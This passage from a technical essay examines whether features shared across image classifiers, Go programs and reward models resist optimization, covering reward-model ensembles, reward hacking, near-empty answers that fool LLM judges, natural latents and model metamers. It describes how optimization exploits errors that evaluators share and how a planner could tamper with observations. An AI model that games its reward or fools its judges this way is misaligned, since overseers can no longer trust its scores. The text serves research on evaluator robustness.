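where r is the reward model's score. A lead of 2 points corresponds to 88%. The developer can then generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n), or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Either method can raise the score without improving the answers, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization.

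Optimizing against an ensemble of reward models resembles attacking an ensemble of surrogate image models, except that the designer hopes the optimization will not find an error the models share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach in a simulation. A large "gold" reward model stood in for people, labelling the training pairs and later judging the results. Five smaller reward models learned from these labels. They started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning on preferences.

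The researchers combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models. With best-of-n on up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the variance-penalized mean showed no overoptimization, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. The plain mean did lead to overoptimization with the wrong labels. With reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimization also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model's outputs.

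In this design, the gold model both produces the labels and judges the results, so any systematic bias in its labels counts as correct and can't show up as an error. Human labels may contain biases that every reward model trained on them learns and that nobody would want an AI to maximize.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used real preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, so each also saw a different sample of the pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. A pretrain ensemble combines one reward model from each of the five pretraining runs, while a fine-tune ensemble combines all five from the same run.

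On ordinary test pairs, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate. But when one model picked the best of several answers, models from other pretraining runs rated its choices much lower than models from the same run did. Given 16 answers, two models from different runs ranked a different one first more than half the time. Much of what the optimization exploited was therefore specific to one pretraining run.

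The next table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original language model.

| What selected the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean score | 90.0% |

Pretrain ensembles also did better under reinforcement learning, but some patterns appeared with every reward model. On the helpful-assistant task, the share of answers in list form grew from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% for the pretrain ensemble and three of its members, even though lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and omitted numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

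A change of style isn't necessarily a loss of quality, but Eisenstein and colleagues also show a long reply that fails to answer the question and still gets a high score from every reward model in an ensemble. They explain that optimization moves the outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their agreement there is misleading, much as it is when several Go programs misjudge the same ring of stones.

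Later work has often tried to reduce the computation that ensembles require. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers, as well as designs that average the weights of several reward models into one. However, members that share a network lack the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

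### Common error in theory and in later tests

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging can remove. In a simple version, the error of judge j on an answer is c + u_j, where c is common to all the judges and the u_j are independent of c and of one another. For J judges with equally variable individual errors,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

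The common error doesn't shrink as J grows, and it doesn't affect disagreement. If the errors are normally distributed, the average error has some variance v. When the search picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the winner's score then exceeds its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. The table applies this bound to an invented case with Var(c) = 0.2 and Var(u) = 0.8.

| Judges | Variance of average error | Limit for 16 answers | Limit for 10,000 answers |
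|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Very many | 0.20 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Adding judges helps a lot at first, but a longer search can cancel the gain. The limit is slightly higher with five judges and 10,000 answers than with one judge and 16 answers.

Coste and colleagues' more cautious scoring rules have the same weakness, because the lowest of several scores still contains all of c, and subtracting the variance penalizes only disagreement. No one can estimate c from the judges' scores alone, either. Afrin and Shihab point out that adding any quantity to an answer's supposed quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Without an outside check on quality, high scores from every judge are therefore equally consistent with a good answer and a shared mistake.

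*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from optimizing a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough on the original model's outputs. It also derives a rate of convergence for ensembles. But an ensemble's average can only get close enough to the true reward if its members share little error.

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check evaluators' judgments against them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on school-level problems, with the reward coming from four models that judged whether each solution was right. One was the model in training, and the other three came from different developers. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average reward kept rising. Because the reward was an average across the judges, its rise doesn't show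 whether the optimization fooled all four or only some.

Some errors are so widespread that finding them takes hardly any optimization. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many language models then used as judges accepted nearly empty answers as correct. GPT-4o did so in up to 35% of cases on one test, and two large open models did so in 60–90%. These judges came from different developers, although developers train on much of the same public text.

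Outputs optimized against one judge can also score well with others. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to write short texts placed before another model's instructions, using one judge's scores for the second model's answers as the reward. Three other judges also scored these answers higher than those from any competing method. This doesn't prove that the judges share an error, since better answers would also get higher scores from every judge.

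*Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found much less transfer. Nearly all the judges it tested favoured longer answers and one kind of formatting. Their other stylistic biases differed and sometimes pointed in opposite directions, and methods tuned to one judge mostly failed on the rest. The transfer that did occur was stronger in one direction than the other. The paper suggests that some judges picked up the preferences of other judges by learning from text those judges had written. If so, two judges can share an error because one inherited it from the other, as image models can inherit features through shared pretraining.

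### How these cases differ from image perturbations

| | Image perturbations | Go | Reward models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search can change | Pixel values, within a small budget | Its own moves, within the rules | The whole text, sometimes with a penalty for departing from the original model |
| What shows that an input is spurious | People still see the original object | The rules of the game | Known answers, human ratings or another model |
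| What the models usually share | Training photographs and labels | The game and self-play, but not the games played | Preference data, pretraining text or outputs from the same models |

Even without a pixel budget, the inputs can be fairly normal. Best-of-n picks only from answers that the original language model could already have written, and in Go, KataGo itself places every stone of the ring it loses. Such inputs are rare in ordinary data, but they can mislead without being corrupted. Optimizing the score harder doesn't necessarily produce more of the real property, although it sometimes seemed to when image attacks had a large enough pixel budget to draw antlers. The adversaries in Go had great freedom and still found positions that only look safe.

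Errors are also easiest to confirm in Go, because a captured ring of stones was not alive. The evidence on reward models depends more on the choice of judge. Eisenstein and colleagues mostly used a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, then repeated some tests with a language model that had not been trained on them. The language model detected more reward hacking, probably because the larger reward model had learned some of the errors it was supposed to detect. A judge with independent errors causes the opposite problem, because its noise looks exactly like an error that all the other judges share, as Afrin and Shihab show. They propose using two outside judges whose errors are unrelated, ideally judges of different kinds, such as a program that checks answers and a separate language model.

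For Go, the useful outside checks were the rules and human players. Amateurs can learn to see when a ring of stones is in danger and defend it. Comparing KataGo's evaluation with those of Leela Zero, ELF and the transformer would have been less useful, because all four programs tended to make the same mistake, even though they spanned two kinds of architecture and were trained on separate games.

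## From shared features to natural abstractions, premise by premise

Image classifiers, Go programs and reward models have all repeated mistakes made by separately trained models. These experiments don't establish on their own that natural abstractions offer no protection against Goodhart's law. Writing out the argument shows which premises are missing.

1. Independently trained models use common features.
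2. Some perturbations fool several models by moving those features.
3. The perturbed input lacks the property that the features track on ordinary data.

*Conclusion A:* A shared feature can come apart from its property under optimization.

4. Features shared in this way are natural abstractions.

*Conclusion B:* Being a natural abstraction does not by itself protect a concept from Goodhart's law.

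Only premise 4 connects conclusion A, which is about what models have learned, to conclusion B, which is about a kind of concept. Someone who rejects premise 4 can accept every experiment on transfer and still believe that natural concepts are safe to optimize. But conclusion B only rules out a guarantee of safety, so one real example of a natural abstraction that fails under optimization would prove it.

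### What the transfer experiments support

Premise 1 is the safest. The relabelling experiments and targeted transfer both support it for supervised image classifiers, though there is less evidence across training paradigms. *Natural Abstractions* cites mixed evidence from studies of network internals. Different convolutional networks often contain similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But a 2014 comparison found some features in one network that others lacked, and a 2023 study of an algebra task found that networks learned different representations even with the same architecture and the same order of training data. These results are compatible with premise 1, which requires only that some features are common.

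A high error rate alone does not establish premise 2. Nakkiran's adversarial bugs fool a network without moving any feature that other networks use. Engstrom and colleagues also list high dimensionality and concentration of measure among the known causes of vulnerability. Concentration of measure means that points in a high-dimensional space tend to crowd near the edge of any large region, so a short step takes most of them across it. Two classifiers could both be fragile for this reason without sharing any features. But these geometric effects don't explain why a held-out model would choose the attacker's label, so targeted transfer with small perturbations still supports the premise.

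Whether premise 3 is true depends on which property the feature tracks. In ordinary photographs, cats nearly always occur together with a certain fine pattern, and a "cat" feature tracks both. The perturbation adds the pattern without adding a cat. If the property is being a cat, the feature now responds to a picture that lacks it, but if the property is having the pattern, the feature still tracks it. Someone who optimizes the feature usually wants a cat, so conclusion A holds for the case that matters in practice. But the pattern and the cat are not equally good candidates for a natural abstraction, which makes premise 4 harder to assess.

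### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an exact definition of naturalness. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Divide the observations into parts X₁ to X_n. A latent Λ is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent of one another once Λ is known:

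$$P[X=x\mid\Lambda=\lambda]=\prod_{j} P[X_j=x_j\mid\Lambda=\lambda]$$

The other is redundancy, which means that each part on its own is enough to determine Λ:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_j)\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } j$$

Here H(Λ | X_j) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing part X_j. It is zero if the part fixes Λ exactly, and ε allows for approximation. Mediation can also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where the parts are chunks far larger than a molecule. Any one chunk is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one chunk provides almost no information about the motion in another.

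An earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, uses a weaker form of redundancy, in which leaving out any one part barely changes what the observations imply about Λ:

$$P[\Lambda\mid X]\approx P[\Lambda\mid X_{\text{all parts except } j}]$$

Suppose each part is one of 1,000 rolls of a biased die. The strong condition fails because a single roll gives little information about the bias, but the weak condition holds because any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate as all 1,000. The mathematical guarantees get looser as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two halves of 500. Each half gives a good estimate of the bias, so the strong condition then holds approximately.

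Everyday concepts fit neither form neatly. Strong redundancy over atoms would require recognizing a dog from a single atom, which nobody could do. Weak redundancy is too lenient, because a dog remains recognizable after losing far more than one atom.

The main theorem gives a condition under which one agent's latent can be translated into another's. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each satisfying mediation. If Alice's latent also satisfies redundancy, it must be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Alice's latent can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it contains only information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's latent must contain all the information they share, because otherwise X₁ and X₂ would still be correlated once his latent was known.

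Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since the two are trivially independent once either is known. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell argue only intuitively that learning systems will come to use natural latents, and the theorem doesn't show it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the parts have in common, so a system with limited bandwidth should tend to pass it along. It is also the largest variable that every part determines, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. *Natural Abstractions* pointed out in 2023 that no theorem derived convergence from the pressures that shape a learner, and the 2025 paper doesn't supply one.

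### The toy label as a natural latent

In the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues, the label y is a natural latent over the 20,000 weak coordinates, each with mean 0.03y. The coordinates are independent given y by construction, so mediation holds exactly. For redundancy, the next table shows how much uncertainty about y remains after seeing some of the coordinates. Before seeing any, the uncertainty is 1 bit.

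| Weak coordinates seen | Remaining uncertainty about y | Errors by the best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 bits | 48.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.006 bits | 0.13% |
| 19,999 | 0.00005 bits | 0.0011% |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 bits | 0.0011% |

A single coordinate carries almost no information about y, so y fails strong redundancy if each coordinate is a part. It still satisfies weak redundancy, because dropping one coordinate raises the error rate, about 1 in 100,000, by only a twentieth of one percent of its value. If the parts are instead two halves of 10,000 coordinates each, y satisfies strong redundancy too. The theorem then implies that any other latent that makes the two halves independent must determine y to within about 0.011 bits.

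The obvious way to read y from the coordinates is to average them and take the sign. If an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.06 against the label, this readout goes from being wrong once in 100,000 inputs to being right once in 100,000. A better inference method would not help. For an observer who knows the exact probabilities of ordinary inputs, the logarithm of the odds in favour of +1 is

$$\ln\frac{P[y=+1\mid x]}{P[y=-1\mid x]}=0.06\sum_i x_i$$

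When y is +1, this is typically 36 before the attack and −36 after it. The attack doesn't change y, but the observer then favors the wrong label at odds of more than a quadrillion to one. Conclusion B requires only one example, and because y is a natural latent over the coordinates, this is one, provided that B is about what models read from the coordinates.

The definition rules out the readout and keeps only y when the readout is the exact average. The earlier *Natural Latents* makes this point with the die. The bias is a natural latent, but the exact frequencies of the outcomes are not, because anyone who knows them and all but one of the rolls can work out the missing roll. Likewise, in the toy task, anyone who knows the exact average and 19,999 of the coordinates can work out the last one.

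However, taking only the sign of the average removes the digits that cause this problem, and the sign satisfies both conditions almost as well as y does.

| Candidate | Mediation | Weak redundancy | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label y | Exact | Yes, very nearly | Unchanged |
| One weak coordinate | No, the others still share y | No | Shifted by 0.06 |
| Exact average | No | No | Reversed |
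| Sign of the average | Yes, very nearly | Yes, very nearly | Reversed |

Since natural latents over the same parts determine each other, the label and the sign have to be nearly interchangeable, but only on ordinary inputs. Both conditions are averages over the ordinary distribution, so inputs that occur once in 100,000 cases count for very little. The blind spot in Go counts for little for the same reason. A judgement of whether a group is safe could be wrong in one of every 1,000 positions and still leave at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the truth.

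Naturalness also depends on how someone divides up the observations. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of two particles whose positions may share information even though their centre of mass and the distance between them share none. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division.

The toy task shows how much this can matter. We can rotate the axes so that the first new coordinate is the sum of all the weak coordinates divided by √20,000. This coordinate has mean 4.24y and variance 1, and the other 19,999 are pure noise. Leaving out the first coordinate now loses all the information about y, so y is no longer a natural latent over single coordinates. The attack moves each of the original coordinates by a barely noticeable 0.06, but it moves the first new coordinate by 8.5 standard deviations, which anyone could notice. The redundancy that makes y natural in the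 original coordinates therefore also lets the attacker spread a large change over thousands of small ones.

### Are the shared features natural abstractions?

A strict form of the natural abstraction hypothesis nearly implies premise 4. *Natural Abstractions* breaks the hypothesis into smaller claims. Two of them are that a large class of cognitive systems learn only subsets of the same, relatively small body of information, and that machine-learning models belong to this class. If both are true, the non-robust features that image classifiers share come from this body of information. The boundaries of the class are not settled, but Wentworth's working proposal in 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which seems to describe a neural network trained by gradient descent.

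Under the hypothesis, not everything in the common body of information is a natural abstraction. For example, any small patch of a gear can be used to estimate the gear's temperature, its speed of rotation, or an arbitrary weighted sum of the two, but only the temperature and the speed count as natural. A defender could say that a classifier's "cat" score is also a mixture of this kind, and so not a natural abstraction. But many classifiers would then have converged on the same mixture, while the hypothesis predicts that most systems use a roughly discrete set of natural abstractions. As of 2023, no theorem supported that discreteness.

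The more serious difficulty for premise 4 is that premise 3 is ambiguous. If the natural abstraction is the fine pattern that goes with cats, the perturbed picture has that property and the classifier's feature correctly detects it. If the natural abstraction is instead "cat", the perturbed picture lacks the property, but the classifier's feature is only an estimate of the abstraction. Premises 3 and 4 therefore can't both be true of the same thing unless the estimate counts as the abstraction.

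A narrower version of conclusion B still holds. Even if a variable is natural and many models have converged on similar estimates of it, optimization can make those estimates diverge from the variable. The toy task proves that this can happen. The same is probably true for photographs, but it is harder to show because nobody knows whether "cat" is a natural latent over the parts of a picture. The patches of one photograph share the colour of the fur and the lighting, so they are not independent given only that the animal is a cat.

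#### Limited data and immature models

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that current classifiers haven't yet learned the natural abstraction. Most classifiers are trained only on labelled still images, while people see moving scenes in depth and can walk around objects. A model too weak to represent the right concept may rely on a confused substitute, and many models of similar strength may learn the same one. Better models trained on richer data would stop relying on it.

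Capability alone doesn't seem to be enough, since KataGo was far stronger than any human player and still misjudged rings of stones. More data of the same kind may not help either. In the toy task, a learner with unlimited ordinary data would learn the exact probabilities. The 20,000 weak coordinates together would typically contribute 36 to its log odds, and the strong coordinate only 2.9. It would rely almost entirely on the weak coordinates, despite their fragility, because together they are excellent evidence on ordinary inputs.

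The learner would have a reason to trust the strong coordinate if the training set included inputs in which the weak coordinates and the label disagreed. Adversarial training supplies such inputs for small perturbations. The reply is therefore more convincing if it is about which situations the data cover than if it is about the size of the data set or the strength of the model. Accepting the reply also means that agreement between models can't show which stage they have reached, since models that share a confused substitute agree just as models that share the right concept do.

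#### Learners that are too alike

The hypothesis predicts convergence among a wide variety of cognitive systems. Networks that all learned to label photographs by gradient descent may not count as a wide variety, in which case the features they share need not be natural. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* goes much further, arguing that convergence comes almost entirely from similarities between the systems, not from the world.

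The essay illustrates this with a game on a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels. Two agents see the same grid, can make the same moves and have the same limit on program length. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for a white rim and a black inner square. The first agent will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which are useless to the second, and the second will form "rim" and "middle". The essay concludes that systems need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals to converge, and that a hypothesis with so many conditions is close to trivial.

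A commenter who defends the hypothesis replied that the systems do need mostly the same environment, but not the same senses. People can't see infrared light or microwaves, yet they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. The commenter accepted that it would count strongly against the hypothesis if systems under different pressures and goals failed to converge, but only if those systems had general-purpose abilities. Narrower systems use only some of the natural abstractions, and the agents in the pixel game are very narrow.

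This reply weakens premise 4, because most image classifiers are narrow too. It also weakens some of the evidence for the hypothesis, such as the simple representations of trees that Wentworth pointed to in neural networks. If we discount classifiers' shared errors because the classifiers are too narrow and too alike, we should also give little weight to the concepts that similar networks share.

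#### Convergence without naturalness

The account in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* fits this evidence better. It compares concepts to the results of convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all had to move quickly and efficiently through water. But that shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once, and squid hunt in the same water with very different bodies. On this view, learners form similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures, above all the pressure to compress what they know. The similarity can be real and useful but still disappear if the architecture, training or strength of optimization changes.

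For image classifiers, the essay argues that the networks' concepts agree with people's on natural images but diverge quickly under optimization, even when someone is only looking for the picture most like an apple and not trying to deceive the network. The essay's main example of dependence on architecture, the multi-resolution classifier, has not held up, so the results across training paradigms are now better evidence that what models share depends on how they learned. The Go results, however, are a caution against attributing weaknesses to architecture, because a transformer still had one that had seemed to come from convolution.

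Several readers of the essay questioned whether its hypothesis differs much from Wentworth's. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are nearly universal, so concepts that depend only on them would be natural in Wentworth's sense. But the two hypotheses make different predictions about features that many models share because of a narrower pressure, such as the task of labelling photographs. If the convergent account is right, such features should be common, and there is no reason to expect them to persist when the task changes.

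The essay discusses moral concepts as well as apples. Some people believe that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 has learned something close to a general concept of good. If that concept is only convergent, it could match people's judgements in a great many cases and still fail when a system optimizes hard for it. One commenter thought this likely, because human morality is an adaptation to life as an intelligent social primate, and a species organized like ants might have nothing similar.

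On the convergent account, premise 4 is false, so conclusion B no longer follows from the image experiments. Even so, the fact that many models share a feature doesn't show that it is safe to optimize. If shared non-robust features are natural abstractions, then some natural abstractions are unsafe to optimize. If they aren't, then many models can share a feature that isn't natural, and the fact that many models have learned "tree" or "good" doesn't show that those concepts are natural.

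### Pointing a system at the variable

In the toy task, the attack changes estimates of y but not y itself. A defender of natural abstractions might therefore accept the narrower version of conclusion B and propose aiming the system at y instead of at an estimate of it.

The two targets lead to different behaviour even if the system's knowledge is the same. Suppose y is −1 and a planner's goal is to make it +1. The planner can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06, or it can take the harder action that changes y. If it ranks plans by the readout it will compute afterwards, the shift ranks highly. If it ranks them by the value of y that its model predicts, and the model represents the coordinates as effects of y, the shift achieves nothing because the predicted y stays the same. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, such a planner has no reason to change the grades, because its goal is for the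 students to learn.

The planner would still have to estimate y when the coordinates might have been tampered with. Suppose an attacker reverses the weak coordinates with probability q and leaves the strong coordinate alone. If the weak coordinates point firmly to −1 but the strong coordinate, which is right 95% of the time, is +1, the odds in favour of +1 are 19q to 1 − q.

| Probability of tampering, q | Probability that y is +1 |
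|---|---|
| 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 50% | 95% |

The same observations support opposite conclusions, depending on how the system believes they were produced. A model fitted only to ordinary data has no reason to include tampering, so the first row always applies to it. A system that has shifted the coordinates itself could in principle correct for the shift completely, but only if its model represents how its own actions affect what it observes.

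Natural latents don't supply this knowledge. The diagrams in Wentworth and Lorell's proofs describe how a probability distribution factors, which is compatible with more than one causal structure. The earlier *Natural Latents* formally defines a latent as only a rule that gives the probability of each of its values for every possible set of observations. Applied to tampered observations, the rule for y gives the wrong answer with near certainty. Treating y as fixed while the observations change requires adding causal assumptions to the definition.

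Training is another obstacle. People can reward a system for getting the label y right only from their own observations of it, and on ordinary data the sign of the average matches y in all but 1 case in 100,000. A system that targets the sign will therefore earn almost exactly the same reward as one that targets the label. A rough pointer fits both targets, just as it fits both of Wu's ways of counting liberties in Go.

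Even a system with the right target has to predict how each plan would affect y. A network computes this prediction from a description of the plan, and searching through many plans optimizes against the network's output. The search may find a plan for which the prediction is badly wrong, just as a gradient attack finds an image that a classifier mislabels. Aiming at y removes the incentive to tamper with observations in ways the model represents correctly, but it doesn't protect the system from errors in the model.

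Redundancy does offer some protection if the optimizer can't reach all of the evidence. If a model averages all 20,000 weak coordinates and an attacker can shift only a quarter of them by 0.06, the model's accuracy falls from 99.999% to 98.3%. The attacker has to shift half of them to reduce accuracy to chance. A real dog leaves evidence in its shape, its bark, its movements and its genome, and someone who faked all of these would have made something close to a dog. A photograph contains only a little of that evidence, and an attacker can change all of its pixels at once.

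## How to compare optimization against shared and model-specific features

Some features that many models share fail under optimization, but features that only one model has may fail more often. If so, convergence across models would still be useful evidence, though not a guarantee, about which concepts are safer to optimize. Transfer experiments can't settle this because they don't include a matched group of model-specific features. A direct test would optimize inputs for both kinds of feature under the same conditions, then count how often the results have the property that the feature tracks.

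### Model metamers

In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen layer of a network, although the two may look quite different. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used model metamers to test whether networks ignore the same differences that people do.

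Feather and colleagues started each metamer as random noise and changed it by gradient descent until the layer responded to it almost as it did to the natural picture. The search minimized the same relative distance that Jones and colleagues used for inverted images, and ran for 24,000 steps with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They kept a metamer only if the two responses matched much better than those of random pairs of pictures and the network gave both pictures the same label. A metamer that people can't recognize is a spurious input for the whole layer, because every feature in the layer has nearly the same value as it did for the natural picture.

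The photographs came from 16 categories, with 25 in each. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons. For ten ordinary networks, recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance (1 in 16) for the last layers. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for two networks that recognize speech.

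Adversarial training made the late-layer metamers easier for people to recognize, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Favouring smooth pictures during the search also made an ordinary network's metamers easier to recognize, though by less. For every network, late-layer metamers remained harder to recognize than natural pictures.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, the rank correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability was 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust to small perturbations, yet people recognized the metamers of one much more often. So a feature's robustness to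 small perturbations is a poor predictor of what an unrestricted search will produce from it, and an experiment has to measure both.

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which mostly failed to recognize late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 but did better on those from robust networks. Across 219 layers of visual networks and 144 layers of auditory ones, the researchers found that people and other networks tended to recognize metamers from the same layers, with rank correlations of 0.86 for one kind of network and 0.94 for the other. They conclude that much of the mismatch between networks and people comes from invariances specific to individual networks.

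This is some reason to expect model-specific features to fail more often than shared ones. But the correlation includes early layers, whose metamers are easy for nearly everyone, and late layers, whose metamers are hard for nearly everyone, so depth alone would produce much of it. The search also matched all of a layer's features at once and used only one network at a time. A search for features that several networks share would look for inputs that fool all of them, and the networks' judgements might then stop agreeing with people's.

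### Metamers for several networks at once

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, optimized metamers against groups of networks, taking ten steps on one network before moving to the next. They compared four groups with a single convolutional network (VGG19) and a single vision transformer, and tested the resulting images on about 25 networks not used in the optimization.

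Late-layer metamers from both ordinary and robust convolutional networks stayed recognizable to the held-out networks. Those from ordinary transformers were neither recognizable nor natural-looking. Metamers from robust transformers looked natural, but other networks recognized them poorly. Lukas and colleagues report an average recognition rate of 42% for late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

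Requiring a metamer to match several networks therefore seems to remove some spurious inputs, at least for convolutional networks, but the reason is less clear. A metamer for four networks has to match four sets of activations, including those for features unique to each network. The number of constraints alone might bring the image closer to the original, even if the networks shared no features. The convolutional group also didn't include VGG19, so the comparison changed which networks were used as well as how many. Lukas and colleagues report image-quality measures and other networks' outputs, but no experiment with human participants.

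*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients to find pictures that leave a network's response unchanged. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognized these pictures far more often than they recognized metamers made with gradients, even though the pictures were further from the original. A low recognition rate can therefore result from the search method as well as from the features it searched for.

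### Finding features that several models share

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a method for finding single neurons in different networks that respond to the same parts of the same pictures. The researchers took 1,600 pictures from an image generator and recorded where in each picture every neuron was active. They computed the correlation between pairs of neurons across all pictures and positions, and counted two neurons as a match only if each was among the five neurons most correlated with the other. To connect many networks, they matched each one to the generator and kept the generator's neurons that had a match in every network. Around 50 concepts usually remained, including object parts, contours and colours. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies the idea to language models from different families, and to pairs of diffusion models and CLIP models.

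Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, look for shared features with a sparse autoencoder instead, the tool that Gorton and Lewis applied to single networks. The paper uses three networks: DinoV2, which learned without labels; SigLIP, which learned from pictures and captions; and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each network has its own encoder, which turns activations into a sparse code, and its own decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the code, but all three use the same 6,144 code entries.

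1. Run a batch of pictures through the three networks and record their last-layer activations.
2. Choose one network at random, say SigLIP.
3. Use SigLIP's encoder to turn its activations into a code, and set all but the largest few entries to zero.
4. Use the three decoders to rebuild all three networks' activations from this one code.
5. Add up the three errors and adjust SigLIP's encoder and decoder to reduce the total.

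If network i supplies the code, the total error is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left\|A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}\!\left(A^{(i)}\right)D^{(j)}\right\|_F$$

Here A⁽ʲ⁾ holds the activations of network j, Ψ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the encoder of network i, D⁽ʲ⁾ is the decoder of network j, and M is the number of networks. A code computed from SigLIP's activations must also reconstruct DinoV2's, which pushes each entry of the code towards the same meaning in every network.

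Thasarathan and colleagues measure in two ways how far an entry is shared. An entry fires when its value passes a threshold. If p_i is the share of its firings that come from network i, the firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy is 1 if all the networks fire equally often and 0 if only one ever fires. But the networks could fire equally often on different pictures, so the co-firing proportion measures what fraction of one network's firings occur on pictures where the other networks fire too. The entries below are invented.

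| Entry | Firings in networks A, B and C | Firings in all three together | Entropy | Co-firing proportion for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500, 500, 500 | 400 | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 500, 500, 500 | 5 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 500, 500, 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0% |
| 4 | 500, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Only entry 1 is a feature that all three networks share. Entry 2 has the maximum entropy of 1, but it represents something different in each network. In the real results, many entries had an entropy of 1, and another large group had about 0.6, as in the third row. The 100 or so most important entries co-fired 50–80% of the time. Some of the entries that fired only for DinoV2 responded to converging perspective lines or tilted views.

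A dictionary entry that fires in only one network is not necessarily a model-specific feature. According to *SPARC* (2025), which proposes a newer shared autoencoder for vision and language, choosing an encoder at random and aligning the networks only indirectly can make one concept activate inconsistently across them. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that only 23% to 38% of their universal entries, depending on the network, had a close match in an autoencoder trained on that network alone. Whether a feature looks shared or specific therefore depends partly on how the dictionary was trained. It would be safer to try to predict the feature from all of another network's activations on ordinary pictures, and to call it model-specific only if this fails for several networks.

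A well-trained dictionary also doesn't guarantee that an entry corresponds to a concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that common measures of how well an autoencoder has trained don't test this directly. People have to label the pictures to make a comparison within one concept.

### The controlled comparison

Suppose the concept is "dog". The experiment needs shared and specific features that both predict the label, inside the same network.

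1. Collect features of one network that predict "dog" on labelled photographs. Sort them into shared and specific by testing whether networks with other training data and objectives have them too.
2. Attack each feature separately with a fixed small budget, and sort the features again into robust and non-robust.
3. Pair each shared feature with a specific one from the same robustness group that has similar predictive accuracy and gradient size.
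4. Start from pictures without dogs and optimize one feature at a time, with the same method, number of steps, step size and limit on change.
5. Mix the results in random order and ask people, and held-out models from another training paradigm, what they show.

Sorting the features in two ways gives four groups. The features below are illustrations.

| | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | The outline of a dog's head | A fine fur pattern that many networks detect |
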